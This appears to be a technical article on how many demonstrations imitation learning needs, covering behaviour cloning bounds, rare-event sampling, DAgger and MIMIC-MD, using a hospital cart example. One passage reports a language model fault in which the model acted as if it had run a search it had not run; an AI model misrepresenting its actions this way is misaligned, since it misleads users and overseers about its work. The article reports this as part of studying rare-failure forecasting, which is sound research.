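# How many demonstrations it takes to identify a policy

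## What it means to recover a policy from recorded runs

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from recordings of someone or something else performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, a pilot can fly a helicopter manoeuvre without a formula that scores every control movement, and a program can learn from the recorded flights. Self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs have all learned this way. Training a language model on written text takes the same form, since the model learns to predict each word from the words before it. In each case, the aim is to recover the rule that produced a finite set of recordings, and the number of recordings needed depends on what counts as recovering it.

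### A cart with five places to be

Suppose a hospital runs an automatic cart that carries medicine from a loading dock to a ward. The cart can be in one of five places, its *states*, and in each it has two *actions*, "ahead" and "aside". The *transitions* determine where each action takes the cart, and they can involve chance.

| State | "Ahead" leads to | "Aside" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | the hall (49 times in 50) or a shut fire door (once in 50) | the basement |
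| Hall | the ward | the basement |
| Shut door | the hall, after a wait for the door to open | the hall, through a side passage |
| Basement | the basement | the hall, by lift |
| Ward | the ward | the ward |

The cart starts at the dock and takes four actions, so the *horizon*, H, is 4. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens. Here it is 1 if the cart takes its last action in the ward and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *run* (often called a trajectory or rollout) is one recorded sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The *demonstrator* is the agent that produces the runs. Papers often call it the expert, but it need not be good at the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows it to follow an arbitrary policy.

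This demonstrator goes ahead at the dock, in the hall and in the ward. At the shut door, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to wait or take the side passage. It produces only three different runs. In 98% of cases the cart passes through the hall to the ward and stays there. In 1% it waits at the shut door, and in another 1% it takes the side passage. All three runs avoid the basement, end in the ward and earn 1, so the policy's *value*, its average total reward, is also 1. The learner normally receives the states and actions without the rewards.

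### Four targets

The hardest target to recover is the whole policy, which is what the demonstrator would do in every possible state, including those in the basement. A hospital needs this if a porter might leave the cart there.

A more modest aim is to learn what the demonstrator does in the states it visits. For the cart, this means learning that it goes ahead in three places and chooses between two actions with equal probability in the fourth.

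Someone who only needs the medicine delivered only has to match the demonstrator's performance. Both actions at the shut door lead to the hall, so a copy that always waits has the wrong policy at the door but still has a value of 1. The usual measure is *regret*, the demonstrator's value minus the learned policy's value. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) evaluates learners by this difference, using a reward the learner never observes.

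Others want to recover the reward or principle that the behaviour serves, because a principle might still apply in a building with a different floor plan. But it is easy to infer the wrong one, since a reward for reaching the ward and a reward for staying out of the basement both fit all three runs.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) sorts practical methods along similar lines, by whether they fit the demonstrator's policy, its reward, or how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Those frequencies let us say exactly how much of a policy the runs can reveal.

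### Errors that more runs remove and errors that they leave

Let μ(s) be the share of time the demonstrator spends in state s, and ρ(s, a) the share of time it spends in s taking action a. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes a in s, then

ρ(s, a) = μ(s) × π(a|s).

Wherever μ(s) is above zero, dividing ρ by μ gives the policy. Bergerault and colleagues state as a theorem that two policies with the same ρ visit the same states and act identically in all of them. More runs give better estimates of ρ and μ, so the actions in visited states are *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would fix them uniquely. Limited data leaves *finite-sample error*. In 20 visits to the shut door, a fair coin comes up "aside" 13 times or more about 13% of the time, and a learner with only those visits will estimate that the coin is biased, an error that further visits would correct.

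In the basement μ is zero and the division is 0/0. Any policy there fits, as two candidates show.

| State | Share of runs that reach it | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 100% | ahead | ahead |
| Hall | 100% | ahead | ahead |
| Shut door | 2% | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Ward | 100% | ahead | ahead |
| Basement | 0% | aside | ahead |

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of each action taken and each transition. For the side-passage run, this is 1/50 for meeting the shut door times 1/2 for the coin, or 1/100, since every other factor is 1. The product doesn't include what the policy would do in the basement. Any set of recorded runs, however large, is therefore exactly as probable under A as under B, so it gives no evidence for one over the other. Policies that give the same probability to every set of recorded runs are called *observationally equivalent*.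 Rajaraman and colleagues similarly point out that, when the demonstrator is deterministic, all deterministic policies that copy it in every state the recorded runs visited have equal likelihood given the data.

The difference matters once the cart is in the basement, where A takes the lift and delivers but B stays below and earns nothing. A copy that errs once at the dock sends the cart there without any porter intervening. If the copy has A's rule for the basement, the cart still reaches the ward by the fourth step. Other agents can also exploit such differences. Bergerault and colleagues, adapting an earlier result, describe a two-player game in which a learner matches the demonstrators' frequencies perfectly, yet one player gains by steering play into a state the demonstrations never entered. The possible gain grows in proportion to the effective length of the game.

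Gaps in the recording hide parts of a policy, just as unvisited states do. If the hospital's log kept the cart's positions but not its actions, waiting and taking the side passage would look alike, and no number of visits to the shut door would reveal the coin flip between them. In another game from *Matching Multiple Experts*, two policies each spend a third of their time in each of three states, but one earns an average of 2/3 per step and the other loses 1 per step. A record of states alone therefore cannot show even how well a policy performs.

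An empty entry in a finite record can mean that a situation is rare or that the runs never reach it, and the record does not show which. After 50 runs, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that the shut door has not yet appeared, in which case its entry is zero, just like the basement's. More runs will eventually include the shut door, but they will never include the basement. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns of the equivalent mistake in medicine, which is to assume that a drug cannot cause a side effect because no trial patient had it.

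### How long until a rare action appears

The side passage appears in 1% of runs. A single run lacks it with probability 0.99, and n independent runs all lack it with probability 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, that number has to fall to 0.05 or lower:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 runs.

To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour of probability p at least once in n independent runs, n must satisfy (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05. For small p, this takes about 3/p runs. When p is 0.01, it takes 299 runs, or 459 for a 99% chance.

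The same formula can be used in reverse to limit how probable a behaviour is when it has not appeared in n runs. The upper 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, applies this to robots that have not yet failed. Twenty clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and 50 with a rate of up to 5.8%. The same problem arises on a larger scale with language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A clean test of 1,000 queries is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion queries.

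One sighting shows that a behaviour exists but gives little other information about it. Studying a behaviour takes many sightings, and each takes 1/p runs on average, where p is the behaviour's probability per run. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, drew 50 million responses from a small language model for each of 20 prompts, so that a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 would turn up about 500 times. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also needed repeated sightings. They were looking for new kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and assumed that their audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 0.5% chance of missing each. With about 700,000 conversations, they could meet that standard for misbehaviour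 with a rate of at least 0.00286%, which corresponds to 20 expected occurrences. A 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once requires only three expected occurrences.

With an added assumption, a small sample can be used to estimate risk in a much larger one. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to trigger a behaviour, even if it has not done so yet, and assume that the queries most likely to trigger it follow a regular statistical pattern. From 900 queries they forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data.

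### How long to tell two habits apart

A second calculation concerns an action that the learner has already seen. Suppose the demonstrator at the shut door either tosses a fair coin or turns aside 60% of the time, and the learner must decide which, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. The natural test counts the share of visits on which the cart turned aside. Over N visits that share centres on 0.5 with a standard deviation of √(0.25/N) for the fair chooser, and on 0.6 with a standard deviation of √(0.24/N) for the other. In a normal distribution 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so the two error limits meet when

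0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.25/N) = 0.6 − 1.645 × √(0.24/N).

The solution is N ≈ 265, with the dividing line at a share of about 55%. The formula is the one-sided one in *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. The page's recommended correction for counting in whole visits raises N to 275.

These are visits to the shut door, which only one run in fifty reaches, so the learner needs about 13,000 runs to settle a question about one action in one state. Telling 50/50 from 55/45 takes about 1,077 visits, or 54,000 runs, because halving the gap between the candidates quadruples the number of visits needed. By comparison, halving the probability of a rare behaviour only doubles the wait to first see it.

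### What an answer has to specify

The number of runs needed depends on what one wants to learn. For this cart, 13,000 runs are enough to tell whether the coin at the shut door is fair or 60/40, but no number of runs shows what the cart would do in the basement. A rough measure of performance takes far fewer runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs. With 10 runs, the margin is about 30 points when the true rate is near 50%, according to *RoboLab* (2026), which presents a set of simulated robot tasks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that robotics researchers can usually run only 10 to 60 trials per setting.

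The number of runs needed also depends on which policies are candidates. The figure of 265 visits assumes that the demonstrator is one of exactly two choosers. If it in fact turned aside 55% of the time, the test would give one wrong label or the other almost at random. The assumption that the true policy is among the candidates, called *realizability*, rules this out. A wider set of candidates is more likely to include the true policy, but learning then takes more runs. Rajaraman and colleagues let the policy change from step to step, so the hall at the second step and the hall at the third are separate entries, and only runs that met the shut door pass through the hall at the third. If the demonstrator may respond to everything that has happened so far in the run, every history is a separate case. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proves that reproducing such a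 demonstrator's distribution of runs can take a number of runs exponential in the horizon. In its hard cases, with S states and a horizon of H, (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 runs are too few, which is 999,999 runs for 11 states and a horizon of 7.

The tolerated error consists of the largest acceptable mistake and the acceptable probability of making a larger one. That probability also has to account for how the evaluator decides when to stop. If an evaluator keeps adding trials until an ordinary test gives a clear result, the test's stated error rate no longer holds. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that lets the evaluator check the results after every trial, and it needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods of that kind.

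Finally, an answer must include how the runs were selected. The counts above assume independent runs drawn from the situations that matter. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials can share a setup, an operator or one continuous session; if the fire door jams for an afternoon, fifty runs from that afternoon are closer to one observation of the door than to fifty. Keeping only the successful runs also changes the frequencies. Even a large sample can come from slightly the wrong source. Williams and colleagues replayed the openings of real conversations through a model to forecast how often it would misbehave in use. For one fault, using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated environment and the live product.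 A larger simulation of the same kind would only have estimated the wrong rate more precisely.

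## Copying a demonstrator state by state

The simplest way to copy a demonstrator is to fill in a table with one cell for each state at each time step. Nothing links one cell to another, so a run gives information only about the cells it passes through. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out the regret of a learner that uses this method with N recorded runs and no knowledge of the transitions or the reward. They also proved that no other method improves on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. In their setting the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward for a run of H steps is at most H.

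*Behaviour cloning* means learning a policy by predicting the demonstrator's actions from the situations in its runs. When the policy is a table with one cell for each state and step, the learner fills each cell with the action the demonstrator took there. If no run reached a state at a given step, that cell stays empty and the learner picks an arbitrary action. Suppose for now that the demonstrator is deterministic. Then one visit is enough to fill a cell correctly, and the learner can make mistakes only in empty cells.

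### The probability of reaching an empty cell

Let p be the probability that the demonstrator is in state s at step t. As with any rare behaviour, N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. An empty cell does harm only if a later run reaches it, so its expected contribution to the error is

p × (1 − p)^N.

This product is small for common states, which the runs almost certainly include, and for very rare ones, which later runs hardly ever reach. It is largest at p = 1/(N + 1), where it is at most 4/(9N). Adding up all |S| states gives the expected probability that the demonstrator, at a given step of a new run, stands in a state that the recorded runs missed at that step:

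ε ≤ 4|S|/(9N).

Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*. With 100 states and 1,000 runs it is at most 4.4% per step.

Even unlimited runs cannot show what the demonstrator would do in a state it never visits. Such a state adds nothing to the sum in the error bound, because its visit probability p is zero, so the bound can shrink towards zero while the action there remains unknown. The bound covers only new runs that start the way the demonstrator's did.

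A second demonstrator shows which action to take only in the states it visits. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) studies learning from several demonstrators with different priorities, and its lower bound includes states that only one of them visits. Runs from any other demonstrator, however many, contain no information about the right action in those states.

### How one mistake can cost the rest of the run

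Until its first mistake, the copy behaves exactly as the demonstrator would. After it, the copy may be in a part of the table that is entirely empty, and in the worst case it earns nothing more. The probability of a mistake at or before step t is at most tε, so the expected loss at step t is at most tε too. Over the whole run this comes to

ε × (1 + 2 + … + H) = ε × H(H + 1)/2.

Substituting the bound on ε gives a regret of at most (2/9) × |S|H(H + 1)/N, which is of order |S|H²/N. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer run has more steps at which to make a mistake and more reward left to lose after each one.

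Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a policy which errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's states can incur up to H²ε more total loss than the demonstrator over H steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from sequence prediction that shows how fast errors compound. A predictor has a 1% error rate when it receives the correct previous symbol. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if the errors were independent.

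Ross and Bagnell's result assumes a given error rate and does not involve the number of runs. They also gave an example in which the loss grows with H², but it concerns one particular policy that errs with probability ε. In that example, a learner that clones the demonstrator has zero regret after a single run, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. The result therefore left open whether a better method could avoid quadratic growth.

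### Why no other method avoids it

Rajaraman and colleagues designed an environment to be as hard as possible for a learner with N runs. It has |S| − 2 rare states, each with probability 1/(N + 1), a common state with the remaining probability, and a dead end. Outside the dead end, the demonstrator's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a fresh random draw from the rare and common states. Any other action leads to the dead end, which gives no reward and has no exit. The demonstrator never enters it, so its total reward is always the maximum, H.

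At any given step, all N runs miss a particular rare state with a probability of about 37%. The demonstrator's action in each cell is chosen at random, so the recorded cells give no information about the missing ones. A learner in a missing cell can only guess, and with two actions it guesses wrong half the time. Every method therefore has an error rate of order |S|/N per step, and after each error the learner loses the reward for the rest of the run. The regret is again of order |S|H²/N, which matches the upper bound.

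This worst case changes with N, since its rare states become rarer as the number of runs grows. In a fixed environment, the missing mass eventually falls much faster. The cart's shut door has probability 0.02 and contributes 0.02 × 0.98^N to the missing mass, which is 0.7% after 50 runs and less than one in a million after 500. The general bound for a single state is still about one in a thousand after 500 runs. The quadratic bound is most relevant to environments with many rare states, where each new run is likely to include a state that earlier runs did not.

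The number of demonstrations needed still depends on the number of states even if the learner knows the reward. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs a family of problems that all share the same reward. Each has X starting states, and at each of them a hidden bit determines which action leads to the good outcome. Data from one starting state gives no information about the others, and a learner needs at least X/(8ε) demonstrations to bring its expected regret down to ε on every problem in the family. For 100 starting states and a regret of 0.01, that is at least 1,250 demonstrations.

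Errors can compound much more severely when actions are continuous than when they come from a table. A copied steering angle, unlike a copied table entry that is either right or wrong, is nearly always slightly off, and an unstable system can amplify the error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

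### An example with 100 states and 20 steps

With 100 states and a horizon of 20, the table has 2,000 cells and the maximum reward is 20. If we ignore constants, the regret bound is 100 × 20²/N, or 40,000/N. For 1,000 runs the bound is 40, which is uninformative because the copy can lose at most 20. The bound falls to 1, or 5% of the maximum reward, at 40,000 runs.

Constants matter here. The derivation above gives 9,333/N, which is less than a quarter as large. The environment with the dead end also gives a lower bound, because with two actions we can calculate the average loss of the best possible learner there.

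| Runs | Bound without constants | Bound with constants | Average loss of the best learner in the hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

So 1,000 runs guarantee an average regret of less than half the maximum reward, though by the simplified formula they would guarantee nothing. The formula is still reliable for how the number of runs needed scales. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it, and doubling the number of states doubles it.

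These are averages over all the sets of runs the learner might have received. Someone with a single set may want a bound that holds for 95% of the possible sets. With the constants that Rajaraman and colleagues give, that bound is about five times as large. It is 1.2 for 40,000 runs and again uninformative for 1,000.

Learning from demonstrations still takes fewer runs than trial and error. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) compare the cloning rate with the best possible rate for reinforcement learning, in which a learner receives rewards but has no demonstrator. That rate is √(H³|S||A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and ignoring constant factors, reaching a regret of 1 in this example would take 1.6 million runs, compared with 40,000 for cloning. The comparison slightly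 favors cloning, because reinforcement learning aims for the best policy and cloning only for the demonstrator's.

### When the demonstrator acts at random

The cart's demonstrator tosses a coin at the shut door, so one visit is not enough to learn its rule. For demonstrators that act randomly, Rajaraman and colleagues use a learner that takes each action with the same frequency as the demonstrator did in the recorded visits to that cell. Its regret is at most of order |S|H² log(N)/N, almost the same as the previous bound.

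The proof replaces this learner with one that earns as much on average but always repeats, in each cell, the action from the first run to reach it. That action is a draw from the demonstrator's policy, so the copy loses nothing, averaged over all possible sets of runs, as long as it stays in recorded cells. Matching the demonstrator's average performance can therefore take far fewer runs than the 13,000 or so needed to tell whether the demonstrator's coin is fair.

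An individual learner can still do worse than the average. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the demonstrator chooses between them with a fair coin. After N visits, the observed share of each action is typically off by about 0.5/√N in one direction or the other. These errors cancel out on average across learners, but an individual learner may well have seen the better action too rarely and so do worse than the demonstrator. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a result by Foster and colleagues that errors of order √(1/N) are unavoidable if the demonstrator is random and may be suboptimal.

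### Why asking the demonstrator does not improve the worst case

Runs by a competent demonstrator rarely show how to recover from a mistake. One remedy is to let the learner act and ask the demonstrator what it would do in each state the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, collects these answers over many rounds and retrains the policy on all of them.

In the worst case, N episodes of this kind give the learner no more information than N demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues show why with the same dead end. A learner that departs from the demonstrator's advice enters it immediately and learns nothing useful from its questions for the rest of the episode. The learner gains the most information by following the advice at every step, which produces another demonstration.

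The argument depends on mistakes being irreversible. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues proved in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* that asking the demonstrator does help when the demonstrator could recover from a single mistake with little loss of reward. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts the states the demonstrator labels instead of the runs, and proves that asking can beat cloning by this measure if recovery loses little reward.

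### Why knowing the transitions does

A map of the environment helps even in the worst case. If the learner knows where every action leads, it can work out how to get back to the demonstrator's usual route after a wrong turn. Rajaraman and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called MIMIC-MD, for deterministic demonstrators:

1. It divides the recorded runs into two halves.
2. In every cell that the first half visits, it copies the demonstrator.
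3. From the second half, it estimates where the demonstrator goes in runs that pass through a cell missing from the first half.
4. It uses the map to choose actions for the missing cells so that its own runs end up in the same places about equally often.

In a missing cell, the learner finds actions with consequences similar to those of the demonstrator's actions. This is enough to perform well, though the learner still does not find out what the demonstrator would do there.

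The regret is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N, which is smaller than the bound for cloning by a factor of √H. By step t, at most a fraction |S|t/N of runs has met a missing cell, and the algorithm has to estimate the demonstrator's distribution over states only for those runs. Estimating a full distribution over |S| states from N runs would give an error of about √(|S|/N). For the smaller fraction, the error shrinks to √(|S|/N) × √(|S|t/N), or |S|√t/N. Summing this error over H steps gives the factor of H^(3/2). When N is less than |S|H, a second bound of order H√(|S|/N) is tighter.

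In the example with 40,000 runs, the bound without constants falls from 1 to 0.22. But the proof's constant of 16/3 raises the guarantee to 1.2, while cloning already has a guarantee of 0.23. With these constants, MIMIC-MD has the better guarantee only for horizons above about 575 steps. This threshold is a limit of the proof and does not mean that the algorithm performs worse on short runs.

The power of 3/2 is the best possible for a general deterministic demonstrator. Rajaraman and colleagues proved this with an environment where, at each step, the demonstrator faces, with probability about 1/N, a choice between a permanently rewarding state and a worthless one. The runs miss a sizeable share of these choices, and the map does not reveal what the demonstrator chose in them. The choices at different steps are independent, so their effects partly cancel, and the uncertainty about the reward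 at the last step grows with √H instead of H.

This example requires the demonstrator to sometimes choose the worthless state. If the learner can assume the demonstrator is optimal, regret in the same environment grows only about linearly with the horizon. With three states and a reward only at the last step, regret need not grow with the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors. If the learner doesn't know how actions change the state, assuming optimality makes no difference to the worst case.

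A learner that doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions can find out by practising, which replaces some demonstrations. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) describes an algorithm, MB-TAIL, that reaches the optimal rate for large samples by running its own trials in the environment. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of practice runs in a related setting, where d known features describe each situation. Even a learner that knows the demonstrator's average features exactly needs at least on the order of d/ε² practice runs for a regret of ε, so halving the regret quadruples that minimum.

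## Copying a demonstrator known to belong to a limited class

The table in the previous section allows for any policy, but real demonstrators are rarely that arbitrary. If an engineer knows that the hospital cart runs one of ten standard programs, one turn at one junction can rule out several of them, along with everything they would have done elsewhere in the building. Foster and colleagues worked out how many runs a learner needs when it has a list of candidate policies, written Π, that includes the demonstrator's policy (the realizability assumption). The number depends on the length of the list and on R, the range of the total reward, with no separate factor for the horizon.

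### Ruling out candidates

Suppose that every candidate is deterministic. The learner discards any candidate that disagrees with the demonstrator anywhere in the recorded runs and keeps one of the survivors. A candidate that would disagree at least once in a fraction p of new runs survives n recorded runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most |Π| × (1 − p)^n, where |Π| is the number of candidates. This falls below a chosen failure probability δ once

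n ≥ log(|Π|/δ)/p,

where log is the natural logarithm. The surviving copy behaves exactly like the demonstrator in all but a fraction p of runs, and in those it loses at most R, so its regret is at most Rp.

With a million candidates, R = 1, a regret of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, this takes 337 runs. A trillion candidates would take 613. The number of runs grows much more slowly than the number of candidates because each additional run removes a fixed share of the bad candidates that remain.

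### Scoring candidates that act at random

A single mismatch does not rule out a candidate that acts at random, so the learner needs to score the candidates. One such score is the *log loss*, which is also used to train language models. It is the sum, over all recorded actions, of log(1/q), where q is the probability the candidate gives to that action. An action with probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 adds 4.6. The recorded runs are most probable under the candidate with the lowest total, because the transitions contribute the same factor for every candidate.

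Foster and colleagues measure the result with the *squared Hellinger distance* between two distributions of runs. This is the sum, over all possible runs, of (√p − √q)², where p and q are the run's probabilities under the two policies. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 when no run is possible under both. For the cart, a policy that flips a fair coin at the shut door and one that flips a 60/40 coin are only about 0.0002 apart, because 98% of runs never reach the door.

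With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate with the lowest log loss satisfies

squared distance ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

If the demonstrator is deterministic, the regret is at most 4R times this distance. Combining the two, with a small allowance inside the logarithm, gives

regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

### Counting spoiled runs instead of wrong steps

Earlier analyses bounded the error rate per step by a quantity of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, then multiplied it by RH because a mistake at any of the H steps could lose the whole reward. The error bound and the factor RH are each the best possible separately, but their product is a looser bound than necessary.

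A copy that makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 runs of 100 steps has an error rate of 0.1% per step. Those mistakes spoil one run in 1,000 if they all fall in the same run, but one run in ten if they fall in 100 different runs. Because the rate per step is the same in both cases, an analysis based on it has to assume the more damaging one. But a copy that goes wrong in one run in ten would almost certainly have disagreed with the recorded data, while one that goes wrong in one run in 1,000 could easily have matched it.

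The proof by Foster and colleagues therefore bounds the regret by R times the probability that a run contains any mismatch. This probability is the same whether the demonstrator or the copy produces the run, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. The proof can thus use the demonstrator's runs, which supply the data, to bound the regret on the copy's runs, which determine its performance, without adding a factor of H. Finally, for a deterministic demonstrator, the probability of a mismatch is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance.

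The bound can still depend on the horizon through the reward or the list of candidates. If each step gives a reward of up to 1, then R = H. If the policy may follow a different rule at each step, the list is far longer. The table applies the bound to the earlier example of 100 states and two actions, for a regret of 1 and a 5% chance of failure.

| Candidates | Runs needed for H = 20 | Runs needed for H = 40 |
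|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | 11,700 | 23,400 |
| A separate rule for each step | 222,000 | 888,000 |

Doubling the horizon doubles the number of runs needed when all steps share a rule, and quadruples it when they do not, in line with the |S|H²/N result for tabular policies. Neural networks usually use the same weights at every step (*parameter sharing*), so they are closer to the shared-rule case.

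No method can do better than linear growth in H in general. Foster and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret of order H/n for an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Such a small problem can be hard if one starting state is rare. Suppose a run starts in that state with probability 1/n and stays there. The candidates differ only in that state, where the right action earns a reward of 1 at every step. As with the rare states in the hard case for tables, the recorded runs all miss that state about 37% of the time. The learner can then only guess, so the expected regret is about 0.18H/n. Asking the demonstrator for advice doesn't help, because the learner can't choose where a run starts.

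### A million candidates and a neural network

For a million candidates, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and a regret of 0.05, the log-loss bound requires

n = 8 × log(2 × 1,000,000/0.05)/0.05 ≈ 2,800 runs.

This is about eight times the figure from elimination, which applies only when every candidate is deterministic and one of them fits the data perfectly.

A neural network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(112 billion) possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 7.8 × 10^10, so the same formula gives 1.2 × 10^13 runs. Networks of this size learn from far fewer demonstrations, so a count of their settings cannot explain why they succeed. The bound is still true, but it counts two settings as different candidates even if they behave almost identically.

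Better measures of a class's size take such similarities into account. For policies that combine d known features linearly, Foster and colleagues obtain a regret of order Rd/n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how many digits each weight has. At one run per parameter, the large network would still need billions of runs. Foster and colleagues leave open what measure would give the right number of runs for any policy class.

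### Tests with walking, shooting and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about the horizon by training copies of neural-network demonstrators. Each copy started from new random weights but had the same architecture as its demonstrator, which guaranteed realizability. They scaled the rewards to keep the total comparable across horizons, so longer runs should make copying harder only if they also require a more complex policy.

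In Walker2d, a simulated figure walks to the right by controlling its joints through six continuous actions. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the policy receives the screen image and chooses among nine actions. Both demonstrators were deterministic. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, with the number of runs fixed, regret stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. The researchers suspect the longer runs helped because each contained more examples of the same rule.

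The language task gave a different result. A small transformer received a string of brackets and had to close all the open ones in the right order, using exactly H symbols. The copy's regret rose with H. The researchers attribute this to the task itself, since longer strings require a more complex policy. They found that a proxy for complexity, based on the size of the demonstrator's weights, also rose with H. In a driving game, both the proxy and regret rose only a little. This pattern supports their explanation, but two tasks and an indirect measure are weak evidence.

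These experiments test how regret changes with the horizon. They do not show that the bound predicts the number of runs needed. The Walker2d network is tiny by current standards, but a bound based on counting all its possible settings would still require millions of runs, whereas one of the experiments used 500.

### When the demonstrator's choices affect the reward

A demonstrator that acts at random can be much harder to match. The regret bound then has two terms, which are, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

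√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The quantity σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect its reward. At each step, one compares the expected remaining reward after the action the demonstrator took with the average over the actions it might have taken. σ² is the square of this difference, averaged over runs and summed over steps. The cart's coin toss has no effect on its reward, so σ² is zero and the slower first term vanishes.

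In the earlier example, where a fair coin toss decides between an action that pays 1 and one that pays 0, σ² is 1/4, the largest value possible when R = 1. With a million candidates and the constants in Foster and colleagues' theorem, the first term alone requires about 20,000 runs for a regret of 0.05, compared with 2,800 in total for a deterministic demonstrator. Halving the regret to 0.025 raises these figures to about 81,000 and 5,600.

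No method can avoid the square root, because in an environment with three states, two actions and two candidate policies, every method has at least a one-in-eight chance of a regret of order √(σ²/n). This bound applies to a single learner's regret, whereas the faster rate for tables in the previous section is an average over learners. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, σ² can be as large as H², and the number of runs needed then grows with the square of the horizon even when all steps share a rule. It grows only linearly if no single action can change the expected remaining reward by more than a fixed amount.

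### When it helps to ask

DAgger, in which the learner acts and the demonstrator labels the states the learner reaches, is best justified in theory when mistakes are *recoverable*. The recoverability parameter μ is the largest expected loss from one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a car that has drifted within its lane and can steer back, and close to H for an early turn into the permanent dead end of the previous section.

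DAgger's regret is at most of order μH log|Π|/n. When the reward at each step is at most 1, the older bound for cloning was H² log|Π|/n, so querying the demonstrator seemed to save a factor of H in recoverable environments. The newer bound for cloning is of order H log|Π|/n, and DAgger's guarantee improves on it only if μ is well below 1. DAgger keeps an advantage for policies with a separate rule at each step, where Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order μ log|Π|/n for a version of DAgger, up to logarithmic factors, compared with R log|Π|/n for cloning.

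Demonstrations alone may not show whether mistakes are recoverable, because μ depends on what the demonstrator would do after an error it never makes. In the cart example, μ depends on the demonstrator's rule for the basement, which the demonstrations don't record.

Asking can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second action can correct any first choice. A learner that asks can ignore the complicated rule and learn the correction in a few episodes. If a learner has only demonstrations and must return a policy from the list, it needs a number of runs proportional to log|Π|. In another example, a state that the demonstrator never enters reveals which policy it follows. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the policy almost at once,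 but DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't seek out such states.

The largest gap appears when the learner tries to recover the rule behind a demonstrator's noisy actions. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) describes a demonstrator that moves down a tree with two branches at every junction, taking its favoured branch with probability 3/4. The learner's target is the path that follows the favoured branch at all H junctions, which leads to the one endpoint with a higher reward.

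A recorded run follows the whole path with probability (3/4)^H. For 40 junctions, that is about one run in 100,000, and for 80 it is one in 10 billion. Runs that leave the path give no information about the junctions further along it. Sekhari and colleagues state that on the order of 2^H runs are required, but one case in their proof supports only about (4/3)^H, which is still exponential in the horizon.

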